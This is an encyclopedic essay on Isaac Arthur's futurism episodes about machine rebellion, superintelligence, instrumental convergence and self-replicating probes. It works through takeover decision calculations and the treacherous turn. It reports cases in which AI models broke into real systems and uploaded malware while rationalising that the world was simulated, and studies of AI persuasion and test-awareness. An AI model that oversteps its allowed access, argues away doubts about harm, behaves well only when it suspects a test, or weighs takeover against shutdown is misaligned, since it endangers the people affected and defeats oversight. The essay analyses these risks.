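# Isaac Arthur on machine rebellion and superintelligence

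## Who Isaac Arthur is and how his AI episodes work

Isaac Arthur is an American futurist and science communicator who hosts Science and Futurism with Isaac Arthur (SFIA), a YouTube channel and podcast about the long-term future of humanity. Most episodes deal with space colonization, very large engineering projects or alien civilizations, but he has also covered artificial intelligence repeatedly since 2016. He asks whether intelligent machines would turn on the people who built them, what a machine with a badly chosen goal would do, why we don't see such machines if alien civilizations built them, and how people would live alongside minds much greater than their own. Arthur's background is in physics and space advocacy, and he has not worked as an AI researcher.

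### Career

Arthur graduated at the top of his class from Kent State University in Ohio in 2001 with a degree in physics. While studying, he held a research internship at the United States Air Force Institute of Technology. He began graduate work in biophysics but left to join the U.S. Army, where he served for seven years, including time in Iraq and Germany.

He founded SFIA in 2014, some years after leaving the Army. TheTVDB's *All Seasons*, an online episode guide, dates the first video to September 17 of that year. That video was an overview of megastructures, from space stations to Dyson spheres, which are structures built around a star to collect its light. The next three videos, from the first half of 2015, were about why we see no aliens. Both interests still shape the AI episodes, where Arthur often treats a machine mind as something that needs energy and material and might spread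 between stars.

The National Space Society, an American nonprofit that promotes space settlement, gave Arthur its Space Pioneer Award for education through mass media in 2020. He became the society's president in March 2023.

### Five terms

Superintelligence means a mind far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. Some people define it more strictly. For example, the introduction to Clearer Thinking's podcast interview *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026) refers to systems that could outperform all humans at every cognitive task.

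Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend. In *AI Alignment*, Arthur (2025) asked a broader question: whether we can build AI "that truly serves humanity". Solving alignment in the first sense would not settle this question, because a system could obey its owner perfectly and still serve everyone else badly.

In an intelligence explosion, AI improves AI, and each generation speeds up the next. Researchers at AI companies discuss this as a practical matter. In *Import AI 437*, an issue of a newsletter on AI research, Clark reported on a paper by Facebook researchers who think building self-improving AI is dangerous because people might misuse it and it might be misaligned. They would rather have humans and machines work together on a smarter system.

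The technological singularity is a supposed point after which machine intelligence grows so fast that humans cannot foresee what follows. The description of SFIA's *Technological Singularity* (2016) defines it slightly differently, as "an accelerated rush in processing speed improvements culminating in a super-mind". The usual definition is about what humans can predict, while SFIA's is about hardware and the mind it produces. The difference matters because processors could keep getting faster for decades without producing a mind that nobody can follow. An intelligence explosion, which would produce superintelligence, is one way a singularity might happen.

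The Fermi paradox is the puzzle that the universe is vast and old, yet we see no sign of other civilizations. It bears on AI because any disaster that regularly strikes technological species, including one caused by their own machines, should already have happened elsewhere.

### The AI episodes

SFIA has released these main episodes on AI:

- September 8, 2016: *Technological Singularity*. Arthur examines the idea of the singularity and some misconceptions about it.
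- November 30, 2017: *Machine Rebellion*. Arthur takes the old fear that AI will turn on humanity and separates the versions that might be valid from those that need not cause alarm.
- September 1, 2019: Arthur and Warburton's *The Paperclip Maximizer*. The title refers to an imagined AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which turns everything it can reach into them.
- February 9, 2020: Arthur and Guern's *Coexistence of Humans & AI*. The two writers ask whether humanity can survive its own creations and learn to live with them.
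- 2020: *After AI*. The subject is everyday life once AI has arrived.
- September 9, 2021: *Human-Machine Teaming*. Arthur looks at how people and machines already work together, and how that might change as AI develops.
- April 10, 2025: *The Fermi Paradox & Zombie AI*. The subtitle asks whether rogue machines are hiding in the cosmos.
- May 25, 2025: *Ancient Machine Monitors*. Arthur discusses machines left to guard planets or civilizations, an idea he traces to Arthur C. Clarke's story "The Sentinel".
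- August 28, 2025: Arthur's *After the Singularity*. He sets out several kinds of society that might follow an intelligence explosion.
- August 31, 2025: *Jupiter Brains & Mega Minds*. The question is how big a superintelligent mind could get.
- October 16, 2025: *AI Alignment*. Arthur covers what alignment means, the main approaches to it, and its political side.
- October 26, 2025: *Caretaker AI & Genus Loci*. The episode is about machines that look after whole planets and habitats.
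- January 4, 2026: *Berserker Aliens*. Berserkers, in science fiction, are self-replicating machines that seek out and destroy life.
- March 12, 2026: *What Happens When AI Runs the Entire Economy?*
- May 21, 2026: Arthur's *Don't Panic*. He offers a guide to present-day AI, its risks and its limits.

SFIA has also made episodes on government by AI, on androids, and on "grey goo", a hypothetical mass of tiny self-replicating machines that have run out of control. Another covers Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help build it.

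AI is still a side subject for the channel, which covers space habitats far more often. LanguaTalk's podcast listing for *Science & Futurism with Isaac Arthur* has about fifty separate releases between the start of November 2025 and the start of April 2026, a little more than two a week, and only one has AI in its title.

Arthur wrote *The Paperclip Maximizer* with Mark Warburton and *Coexistence of Humans & AI* with Jerry Guern. The credits for *Machine Rebellion* name no writer but list sixteen script editors, including Warburton. Arthur has sole writing credit for *After the Singularity*, *AI Alignment* and *Don't Panic*. Those three are the safest guide to his own opinions, because an argument in a co-written episode may have come from either author.

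The episodes' portrayal of AI has changed over the decade. In early 2020 Arthur and Guern described AI as limited to "only the most simplistic computers and robots", so coexistence was a matter for the future. By May 2026 Arthur was describing a technology that is already changing the world, though "not quite the way headlines suggest". *Don't Panic* has a chapter of about ten minutes on how AI works, a longer one on why people are panicking, and another on the economic shock. The date of an SFIA episode on AI therefore matters when citing it. Arthur made *Machine Rebellion* in 2017, before he could draw on any experience with today's AI agents.

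### Method

Arthur usually starts from a familiar science fiction scenario. He asks whether it could happen under known physics and whether those involved would have a believable reason to act as the story requires. Then he changes the assumptions and looks at how the scenario changes. SFIA's stated aim is to keep discussion "anchored in known science and plausible engineering" and to consider how something might be achieved as well as whether it is possible.

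SFIA's *Hive Minds*, for example, starts with a stock science fiction idea, the linking of many minds. Arthur distinguishes between minds that stay separate but act together and minds that fuse into a single new entity. He then turns to networked intelligence in general, and asks how realistic it is and what benefits it would bring.

The distinction between a loose network and a fused mind matters partly because of signal delay. Light takes about eight minutes to travel from the Sun to the Earth, and no signal goes faster. A fused mind spread over that distance would wait many minutes for one part of itself to answer another, and might not hold together as one mind. A loose network could tolerate the delay, as people who exchange letters do. The two kinds of hive mind also differ in their motives, since members of a network keep their own interests and may want to leave, while a fused mind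 has no separate members who could object.

Arthur also habitually sorts ideas. In SFIA's *5 Fermi Paradox Explanations I Love, 7 That Fall Flat* (2025), he picks five explanations for the silence of the universe that make sense to him and seven popular ones that he thinks fail under closer scrutiny. He sorts fears of AI in the same way in *Machine Rebellion*. In *After the Singularity*, he goes through four scenarios in turn and later devotes a chapter to why "even godlike minds might struggle".

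This method suits some subjects better than others. Physics can settle many questions about a rotating space habitat. An engineer can, for example, calculate the load on the hull and compare it with the strength of steel. Physics also limits a machine mind, since computation needs energy and gives off heat. But physics is little help in predicting what such a mind would want, and arguments about machine rebellion usually depend on that. Whether a motive is plausible is a judgment, and people tend to make it by comparing the machine to humans, animals or human institutions, which it may not resemble. So Arthur's conclusions about what machines could do are generally better supported than his conclusions about what they would choose to do.

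Starting from fiction also has a drawback. Novels and films tend to feature dangers that make good stories, such as a war between humans and robots, so a method that begins with them can miss less dramatic failures, such as an AI that gives slightly wrong results in a million offices without anyone noticing. Arthur's recent work partly corrects this. *Don't Panic* has chapters on AI as "invisible infrastructure" and on its economic effects, neither of which is a standard plot.

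### Audience and influence

SFIA's website lists over a million subscribers worldwide, more than 800 long episodes and roughly a thousand videos in all, but does not date these figures. An older biography, the Lifeboat Foundation's *Isaac Arthur*, lists 294,000 subscribers and about 150 videos, so the subscriber count has more than tripled since then. However, subscribers have not necessarily watched any particular episode.

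Arthur has also given guest lectures and presentations at the United States Air Force Academy, at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which does defense research, and at the RAND Corporation, a policy research organization. He has worked with other science communicators, including the astrophysicist Paul Sutter and Fraser Cain, who publishes the space news site *Universe Today*. He also advises science fiction writers and game makers, including the designers of *HADES 9*.

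This record shows that many people know Arthur's work and that some institutions think him worth hearing, but most of the record concerns space. The National Space Society honored him for public education about space. SFIA's biography lists where he has lectured but not the topics, so it is not evidence that anyone at RAND or Lincoln Laboratory took advice from him on AI.

Neither Arthur's audience nor his awards show whether he has changed what the public believes about AI. Finding that his viewers fear a machine uprising less than other people do would prove little by itself, since a channel that is hopeful about technology probably attracts people who were already hopeful. Any claim that he has calmed or alarmed the public about AI is a guess without a study that asks people for their opinions before and after they watch the episodes and compares them with similar people who watch something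 else.

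## Why a machine that wants to survive might not attack

*Machine Rebellion*, an SFIA episode from November 2017, contains Arthur's fullest argument about whether an AI would go to war with humanity. He assumes the machine is highly intelligent and has no compassion, and argues that if its main goal were survival, it would usually decide that war wasn't worth the risk. A machine with a different main goal might reason differently.

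Science and Futurism with Isaac Arthur uses four claims to argue that a machine that wants to survive might not attack. People able to build such a machine would also give it safeguards. If the safeguards looked weak, the machine should suspect a trap. It could never be sure what humans held in reserve, or who else might be watching. And it would have safer ways to get what it wanted, such as hiding, bargaining, leaving or winning people's trust. Other writers have disputed all of these claims in discussions of AI risk in general, though not in reply to Arthur.

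### Skynet and the off switch

Arthur says that murderous machines in fiction nearly always come about by accident, because no large group of sane people would set out to exterminate humanity. Their makers either fail to notice that the machine has become conscious, or notice and think they can control it. Arthur thinks such an accident is possible but unlikely, since real researchers know these stories and think about the dangers in detail. He compares an AI emerging unnoticed to Bigfoot walking around a convention of Bigfoot hunters and shaking hands.

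Arthur's test case is Skynet, the American defense computer in the *Terminator* films. Skynet becomes conscious, its operators try to turn it off, and it launches nuclear missiles at the Soviet Union, which fires back. It acts only to survive, not on behalf of an oppressed class of robots. Arthur points out that the operators could switch Skynet off long before its intercontinental missiles landed. Even operators who trusted the machine would want a manual switch in case of a virus. He guesses that the switch would work in a second, or in a minute if two people had to turn keys.

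This comparison shows that the attack would not save Skynet. It is less reassuring for people, because switching off a computer does not stop a missile already in flight, and someone has to know when to switch it off.

That second weakness has since become a practical problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four cases in which the company's Claude models broke into real outside computer systems. All four happened during hacking exercises in which a model has to find hidden text on a practice target. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic found three of the incidents in a search of about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed them in July. The search missed the fourth, which dated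 from January, and the company discovered it only in August.

In the January case, the model tried to stop. It had accidentally made its practice target unreachable, so it could not finish the exercise, and it gave the command to abort. Another configuration error kept the command from working. The model tried to give up seven more times, but between attempts it kept looking for a way to finish and broke into a stranger's machine. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) mentions a similar problem at OpenAI, which had disclosed nine days earlier that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

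Some of the evidence favors Arthur. The exercises ran without the filters Anthropic puts on its public models. The company later tried those filters on the three incidents it had studied in depth and found that they would have blocked all three. Ordinary safeguards can work very well, but Arthur mistakenly assumed that careful people who know the danger will have them switched on and set up correctly. The incidents were not rebellions, either, since Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight.

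### Suspecting a test

Arthur next considers how weak safeguards would look to the machine. Suppose a new AI finds that it controls a country's whole arsenal and that nothing stands in its way. Either its makers are reckless fools, or they want it to think so. It knows that they can build minds, worry about dangerous AI, and like to speculate about living in a simulation. They also designed all its senses, so they could feed it a false world to see what it would do.

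An attack might therefore end with a "Game Over" message and the real creators deactivating the machine. Arthur suggests that such a test might continue until the machine had voluntarily given up the power to kill everyone, so it could never be sure the test was over, however long it waited.

The idea is older than the episode. *Anthropic capture*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, traces it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). The entry treats it as a way to control an AI. An AI that thinks it might be in a simulation tries to behave in ways its simulators would reward. Arthur's machine can work out for itself that it might be in a simulation, without anyone suggesting it.

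But a machine that suspects a simulation might draw the opposite lesson. If the world is fake, nobody in it can get hurt.

The Claude models often reasoned this way. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library of code that programmers install, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence piece by piece, they judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so about only 1% of its actions. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures by models that mistook the internet for part of the exercise. By September, it thought the models had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue.

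Another experiment isolates the effect of a model's belief about whether its situation is real. An unreleased research model had attacked a company's systems, then backed off when it recognized that the company was real. Anthropic replayed the episode many times from that moment. The model backed off in 5.5% of replays with no change, in none when researchers inserted a statement into its reasoning that the internet was simulated, and in all of them when the inserted statement said the situation was real.

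Anthropic also rebuilt the hacking exercise as a true simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%, but only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Their rates may therefore be a poor guide to how they would treat real targets.

Neither result refutes Arthur outright, because the models' beliefs about being in a simulation differed from the one he describes. His machine imagines a judge who will destroy it if it misbehaves. The Claude models had instructions to break into a target, and thought that doing so was their assignment in the simulation. Believing it is in a simulation restrains a machine only if it also fears a judge. Some models also did harm without believing they were in a simulation. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company and attacked it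 anyway, assuming the organizers had arranged permission.

Anthropic also warns that models may recognize when someone is testing them and behave better for that reason. This is close to what Arthur predicts, but it makes good test results less reassuring. A machine restrained only by the fear that it is being tested would lose that restraint once it could reliably tell a test from the real world.

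### What the machine cannot know

Arthur argues that even a machine that decides its world is real should hesitate to attack, because it cannot foresee everything its opponents might do. A chess player who announces checkmate in four moves assumes that the opponent will not pick up the chess clock and use it as a club. Humans outnumber the machine by billions to one, have committed genocide before, and have invented punishments worse than death. Arthur says a machine that wants to live should treat provoking "the reigning champions of destruction" as a last resort.

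Arthur then asks why chess players don't hit each other with clocks. One reason is that other people would step in, and aliens might do the same if a machine attacked its creators. He connects this to the Fermi paradox. The obvious way for an immortal machine to survive is to gather every resource within reach, yet nobody seems to be doing this. Perhaps nobody is there. But if older civilizations do exist, they could probably crush the newcomer and have so far chosen not to, and exterminating its creators might change their minds. An immortal machine also couldn't blame the genocide on its ancestors, as a biological species could.

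Five days before Arthur's episode came out, Turchin (2017) made a similar case in *Message to Any Future AI*, a text he wrote for AIs to read. According to proto.life's *5 ways to save humanity from a malicious AI* (2021), Turchin thinks alien AIs would judge ours by how it had behaved in earlier dealings.

Unknown observers could want anything, so they might punish a machine for genocide or equally for letting a warlike species spread to the stars. Arthur replies in effect that genocide is more provocative than an attempt at coexistence, which is reasonable if the observers think somewhat as we do. Distance also weakens the threat. News of the massacre would take more than four years to reach even the nearest star, so the alien fleet that Arthur imagines arriving a few months later would have to be close by already. A machine that expects to live for millions of years might still care about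 a fleet that would take longer to arrive.

Arthur considers the rebuttal that humans pose some threat to the machine as long as they exist, even if it is one in a million. If the machine can kill them at a smaller risk than that, logically it should. He answers that the machine cannot know that the risk is smaller, because hidden human defenses and unseen observers both add to the danger of attacking. His answer does not show which risk is larger, but it defeats the idea that any threat above zero makes extermination logical, because the machine has to compare two uncertain risks.

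Arthur gives no figures, but invented ones can illustrate the choice. Suppose the machine values success in war at 1, failure at 0, and coexistence somewhere in between. It sees a 20% chance that it is in a test, where an attack would fail, and a 90% chance of winning if the world is real. An attack is then worth 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The machine holds back if it values coexistence at 0.8, but if it expects people to shut it down soon, it might value coexistence at only 0.3 and attack. Valuing failure at −1 accounts for Arthur's point about fates worse than death. The 28% chance of failure then lowers the value of an attack to 0.72 − 0.28 = 0.44, so the machine holds back if coexistence is worth more than that.

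Much therefore depends on how likely people are to turn the machine off. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, Saklakov (2026) compared the value of cooperation and takeover for a machine that receives one unit of reward at each time step and values each later step at 99% of the one before. If humans have a 1% chance of shutting it down at each step, cooperation is worth about 50 units. A takeover that ends the threat is worth 99 units, minus whatever the machine loses in the fight. Even a small risk of shutdown, repeated indefinitely, gives a machine that values future reward this highly a strong reason to attack.

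But Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds, which removes the uncertainty that Arthur relies on. Suppose instead that a failed takeover leaves the machine with nothing, and ignore any losses from the fighting itself. The machine then needs about a 51% chance of success for an attack to be worthwhile. So uncertainty can deter the machine, but only if it pushes the estimated chance of success below that level, which a vague suspicion that humans might have some hidden advantage would not do.

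An intelligent machine might not take such doubts seriously. Arthur says that only a very stupid AI would assume it knew everything, but Mythos 5, a highly capable system, admitted a doubt and then argued it away. When Anthropic's researchers paused it and asked for the probability that its target was real, it answered 5%. When they asked why it was going ahead, it called the figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2%. Across many exchanges in which the model admitted some chance of real harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it stopped or scaled back only 7% of the time. The possible harm was to other people, however, and a machine afraid for its own life might take more care.

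### Safer ways to get what it wants

The machine also has options other than war. It could pretend to be an ordinary computer while it learned more, though the longer it pretended, the more likely someone would notice. It could go into exile, or ask people to let it live. Arthur's favorite possibility is a trade, in which the machine invents something very valuable, such as a fusion reactor, and offers it in return for its survival or freedom. If the offer fails, the machine is still less likely to be destroyed than if it had tried to kill everyone. A clever and likable enough machine might even persuade people to trust it completely.

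In 2017, a machine with more charm than any human was speculation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In written conversations about public issues, AI shifted opinions 6 percentage points further than world-championship debaters did. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for professional fundraisers. Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the fundraisers.

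Most of the advantage seems to come from how much information AI can supply. An unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and only tied with debaters who had extra coaching. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones.

These results support part of what Arthur says. A machine can gain power by talking, and one that can get its way by talking has less need of weapons. But giving away a few pence is a much smaller decision than freeing an AI, and the effects faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's influence on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. A machine that wanted lasting trust would probably have to keep talking to people, as many AI systems already do every day.

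Bargaining has a different weakness in that intelligent parties often fail at it. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) points out that humans are intelligent and still fight wars. Two sides may be unable to make credible promises to each other, may disagree about what is fair, or may misjudge each other's strength. Promises are a particular problem when one side is growing stronger, because that side may break the agreement once it no longer has to keep it.

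A successful bargain could also leave people worse off. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models an AI and humanity dividing a fixed stock of resources. Each side will accept any deal that gives it more than it would get if talks failed. For humans that could be very little, so they might rationally agree to terms that leave them poorer than they were before AI existed.

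Suppose AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands. By Mohseni's formulas, people then need a fifth of all resources to live as well as they did before. If the AI does not care about them, trade can secure that fifth only while the AI would lose more than a fifth of its output without human labor and infrastructure. Once it needs nothing from humans, they can secure their share only if they are able to destroy more than a fifth of what it could produce. Mohseni expects both kinds of leverage to shrink as AI improves.

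So even if Arthur's argument is correct, it addresses whether humans survive, not how well they live. A commenter on *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, an open letter that gives future AIs reasons to preserve humanity, similarly worried that such reasons might persuade a machine to keep people alive without giving them lives worth living.

### The treacherous turn

The most serious objection is that a careful machine might hold back today only because an attack would be safer later. This is consistent with nearly everything Arthur says about caution.

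Bostrom described this possibility three years before the episode, in a passage of his book that a university website reprints as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. He imagines a period of years in which machines become safer as they get smarter. Driverless cars crash less, and military robots kill fewer bystanders. Researchers then test a far more general AI in a closed environment, and they let it out because it behaves better as it gets smarter. The AI cooperates while it is weak, then strikes without warning once it is strong enough. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn, after which greater intelligence makes an AI more dangerous instead of safer.

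Several of Arthur's own points make this plan more attractive. He says that the machine is effectively immortal and can wait a long time, and that it should gather information before it acts. In the invented example, an attack was worth 0.72, so a peace worth 0.8 was enough to prevent it. If the machine waits until it sees only a 2% chance of being in a test and a 99% chance of winning otherwise, an attack is worth about 0.97, and the same peace is no longer enough.

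Arthur allows that a charming machine might plan to betray people once they trusted it completely, but he asks what it would gain. By then people would pose no realistic danger to it, and it could still be in a hidden test or face reprisal from aliens. According to Mohseni, the writer Barnett has similarly argued that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them.

The reply works best if humans can never become dangerous again and have nothing the machine wants, and neither is certain. People use land and energy that the machine could put to other purposes. Arthur also says the machine knows its creators can build something as intelligent as itself. He uses this to argue that it might fear it is being tested in a simulation, but it could also fear that they will build a rival.

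None of the Claude incidents was a treacherous turn. Anthropic found no concealment, and the models acted recklessly, which is nearly the opposite of patient plotting. But this is weak evidence about future systems, because Bostrom's machine would look harmless until it was ready. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehavior this severe, even though the models were not trying to hide it.

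Saklakov shows that if an AI would lose nothing by attacking, and both sides know this, there is no stable peace between them. The possibility of a later betrayal gives humans a reason to shut the machine down now. A machine that foresees this will value coexistence less, which gives it a reason to strike sooner.

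## Machines with the wrong goals, on Earth and among the stars

Caution restrains only machines that put their own survival first. In the second half of *Machine Rebellion*, a 2017 episode of Science and Futurism with Isaac Arthur, the host discusses machines that put a task ahead of their survival and machines that have no mind. He grants that either kind could do great harm without wanting freedom or hating anyone.

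### Robots that do their jobs

Arthur's simplest example is a group of mining robots, less intelligent than people, whose main motive is to find and dig up a certain ore. They might demand a better site, or defect to a company with richer deposits. They might also notice that humans value gold more than titanium, decide they should mine gold, and kill the gold-mining robots and any human who tried to stop them. Such a robot could be logical and even have emotions like ours, but Arthur calls its core motive "perpendicular" to ours.

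The Claude models that broke into strangers' computers in 2026 behaved somewhat like these miners. They were trying to finish an exercise, and other people's property was in the way.

Robots with a kinder purpose can also go wrong. Arthur considers machines like those in Isaac Asimov's stories, which must protect and obey people. Asimov later added a rule that puts humanity as a whole above any individual human. Arthur says that without clear definitions of "human" and "humanity", the robots might confine everyone to pods and feed them pleasant simulations, because the robots could then control everything that might cause injury. The people in the pods might never meet, since they could harm one another.

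Much depends on how the machine defines "human". In one Asimov story, robots that must judge whose orders are most legitimate decide that they count as human and that their own orders come first. In the TV series *Babylon 5*, an alien species programs a weapon to kill aliens but defines the term so badly that the weapon exterminates its makers. Arthur adds that a definition based on DNA could lead a machine to kill cyborgs, other AIs and people with unusual mutations. It might also kill pets, because any animal poses some risk to people.

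His last case reverses the ending of the 2013 film *Elysium*, in which the hero reprograms the computer that runs a luxurious space habitat so that it treats the poor of Earth as citizens. In Arthur's version, someone with a political or selfish motive removes a large part of humanity from its definition of a citizen, and the system expels or kills those people as programmed. The system needs no intelligence to do this, which is why he called the episode "Machine Rebellion" and not "AI Rebellion".

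The deterrents from the first half of the episode are useless here because a mindless system cannot suspect a trap or worry that aliens are watching. It also isn't disobeying anyone, since it does exactly what the last person to edit it wanted. To protect themselves, people need to control who can change the definition, which is a matter of politics and computer security. Arthur notes that the same weakness could help the oppressed if someone programmed machines to value freedom and those machines joined a human revolt.

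### Three routes to AI

Arthur lists three ways to make an AI: letting it learn everything for itself, programming it, or copying a human mind. He expects most real systems to mix these, as a screen mixes red, green and blue light to make other colors.

Arthur considers pure self-learning the most dangerous way to develop AI. Evolution gives living things fairly predictable core motives, such as survival and reproduction, even when their behavior looks bizarre. A male spider that dances for a mate and then gets eaten is still trying to reproduce. A machine that taught itself from very little programming would have no evolutionary history, so Arthur thinks it could be stranger to us than real aliens, who presumably evolved. For example, it might withhold a valuable invention until people built it a tongue with taste buds and brought it a dessert cart.

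Today's language models combine all three. Developers first train them to predict enormous amounts of human writing. This is the closest to copying a human, although it copies what people write, not how their brains work. The models then practice tasks and learn from their scores, which is closer to self-learning. Written instructions add a little of what Arthur means by programming.

Programmers can't fix a trained model's bad definition of "human" by correcting a line of code, as they could in an ordinary program. Nate Soares, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, told the political scientist Yascha Mounk in an interview that when a model threatens a reporter, nobody can work out exactly why.

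On the other hand, Arthur guessed in 2017 that a learning machine would take the lazy path of studying what humans already know, including ethics and poetry as well as mathematics. Language models did begin with human writing, which makes some of his cases less likely, such as the weapon in *Babylon 5* that fails because it misunderstands a word. *Varieties of Doom*, an essay on the ways AI might end badly, claims that AIs will probably understand what we mean, contrary to what Bostrom expected in 2014. But a model could know what its user meant and still pursue something else.

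### The paperclip maximizer

Arthur's example of a dangerous self-learner is the paperclip maximizer. In his version, a factory builds it and lets it learn better ways of making paperclips, until it has turned the whole galaxy, including the people, into paperclips or the machines that make them. It would try to survive only so that it could make more paperclips, and it might tolerate humans who agreed to help.

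The example doesn't quite fit his ranking of the three routes, because the maximizer learns its methods but its makers chose its goal. The danger comes from combining a fixed, badly chosen goal with an open-ended ability to learn, so programming the goal by hand would not make the machine safe.

Arthur distinguishes the paperclip maximizer from *Star Trek*'s Borg, cyborgs that absorb every species they meet. Both turn everything they find into more of themselves, but the Borg's motives resemble those of living things, which grow and reproduce, whereas the maximizer copies itself only because copies make paperclips. Machines with different tasks could also fight each other. Arthur imagines a war between a paperclip maximizer and a machine whose task is to turn everything into habitats for life.

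Arthur and Warburton returned to the subject in 2019, using the maximizer to introduce instrumental convergence, which they described as two entities with "wildly different ultimate goals" acting very much alike. They considered the idea very important in preparing for future automation.

Bostrom made both the maximizer and instrumental convergence widely known. In *Superintelligence*, he argued that an intelligent agent could have almost any final goal, so greater intelligence would not make a machine want what we want. He also argued that agents with very different goals would still find the same things useful: survival, keeping their present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. A machine that wanted only to calculate the digits of pi could therefore have a reason to take the matter and energy that people need. Bostrom argued from these claims that catastrophe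 is the "default outcome" of creating superintelligence.

### Would a superintelligence really want more?

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, accepts for the sake of argument that a superintelligence could want anything, and asks what it would then do. He points out that something can be useful to have but not worth the trouble of getting. A billion dollars would help Gallow achieve his goals, but he doesn't try to become a billionaire, because he values his time more and would probably fail. Similarly, a machine that wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to gather resources or improve its mind first, because that would make you wait longer.

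Gallow then treats the machine's desires as a random draw from all possible desires and calculates which choices they would favor. He finds that the machine leans toward choices that leave less to chance, toward keeping its present desires, and toward choices that give it more options later. He finds no similar tendency toward survival, greater intelligence, better technology or more resources, and concludes that the argument gives Bostrom at best weak support.

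A machine with random desires would tend to prefer having more choices. Suppose one door leads to a single outcome and another leads to a choice among three, and the machine's desires rank all four outcomes at random. Its favorite will be behind the second door three times out of four. But preferring more choices is not the same as wanting power or survival, because all three outcomes might be ways for the machine to switch itself off.

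Gallow considers the objection that a superintelligence could acquire resources and technology at much lower cost than we can. He answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the costs will be low is assuming something about what the machine wants. This is right about costs such as effort or boredom, but less convincing about the risk of failure, which Gallow himself counts as a reason not to pursue wealth. A more capable machine would fail less often at most things, whatever it wanted.

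Gallow's random draw also leaves out the open-ended desire that makes the paperclip maximizer frightening. The milk robot can finish its task, but the maximizer always prefers one more paperclip, and more material nearly always lets it make more. Companies are more likely to build machines with open-ended goals, such as raising profits, than a random draw would suggest. Even the tendencies Gallow accepts could cause trouble, because a machine that wants to keep its present desires has a reason to resist anyone who tries to correct them.

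Gallow's argument weakens the claim that catastrophe is the default, but the danger could still be serious. Even a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe would be alarming, though Bostrom would be wrong to call that the default.

Gallow himself says that training a machine for a task might make it more likely to want to do that task, and he calls for less speculation and more empirical research. Training could also give a machine a goal that its developers didn't intend but that isn't random either. A model rewarded for high scores might come to care about the scores themselves, much as the mining robots chase gold because humans value it. Nobody would notice the difference as long as high scores and good work went together. But a machine that cared only about its score would have a reason to seek control over the grading, as instrumental convergence predicts.

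### Probes, berserkers and zombies

A machine whose goal requires endless resources would spread beyond one planet. People usually imagine it doing this with a self-replicating probe, which lands on an asteroid or moon, builds copies of itself from local material, and sends them to other stars. The physicist Frank Tipler took the idea from the mathematician John von Neumann's work on machines that copy themselves. If each probe made two more, 37 generations would produce over 130 billion, roughly one for every star in a galaxy of about a hundred billion.

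The astronomer Michael Hart had already calculated that a civilization could cross the galaxy in 650,000 to 2 million years with ships moving at a tenth of the speed of light, according to *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026), an article on the interstellar travel website Centauri Dreams. The site's *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) reports that Tipler allowed about 300 million years for self-replicating probes.

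A rough calculation, separate from theirs and from Arthur's episodes, suggests that probes crossing the galaxy would spend more time building copies than travelling. Suppose they cross 100,000 light-years at a tenth of light speed, in hops of 10 light-years, and spend 500 years building copies at each stop. The travel takes 1 million years and the 10,000 stops take another 5 million. The total of 6 million years is under 0.1% of the age of the galaxy, which is about 13 billion years old. Even if each stop took 5,000 years, the crossing would take only 51 million years, or about 0.4% of the galaxy's age.

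Energy would not be much of an obstacle either. According to Universe Today, sending a 10-kilogram probe at 1% of light speed would take 4.5 × 10¹³ joules, which a large power station produces in about half a day. The article also argues that an AI would expand to reduce risk, since a mind confined to one planet or star system could lose everything in a single disaster. This is instrumental convergence applied to space. Gallow's objection is relevant here too, because an AI with a small task to finish might not care what happened to it afterward.

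SFIA's *Self Replicating Machines* (2016) came out a week after Arthur's first episode on the singularity and covered von Neumann probes, grey goo and berserkers, mainly in connection with exploring and colonizing space. The same basic machine can be any of these, depending on its instructions. A berserker might destroy life because someone built it as a weapon or because its instructions went wrong.

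Berserkers might explain why the galaxy is silent, but they make it harder to explain why life on Earth has survived. Life has existed here for more than 3 billion years, hundreds of times longer than probes would need to cross the galaxy. So if berserkers exist, they are rare, or they ignore microbes and wait for technology. Our survival is only weak evidence against the kind that waits. A berserker 50 light-years away would have detected our early radio broadcasts only a few decades ago, and at a tenth of light speed it would need 500 years to get here.

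Carl Sagan thought no sensible civilization would build unrestricted replicators. IFLScience's *The Berserker Hypothesis* quotes his warning that the replicators would not stop until they had turned the whole universe into copies of themselves. Sagan expected advanced civilizations to forbid such probes and destroy any they found. This would work only if every civilization were careful or the careful ones caught every mistake, because a single reckless builder could fill the galaxy.

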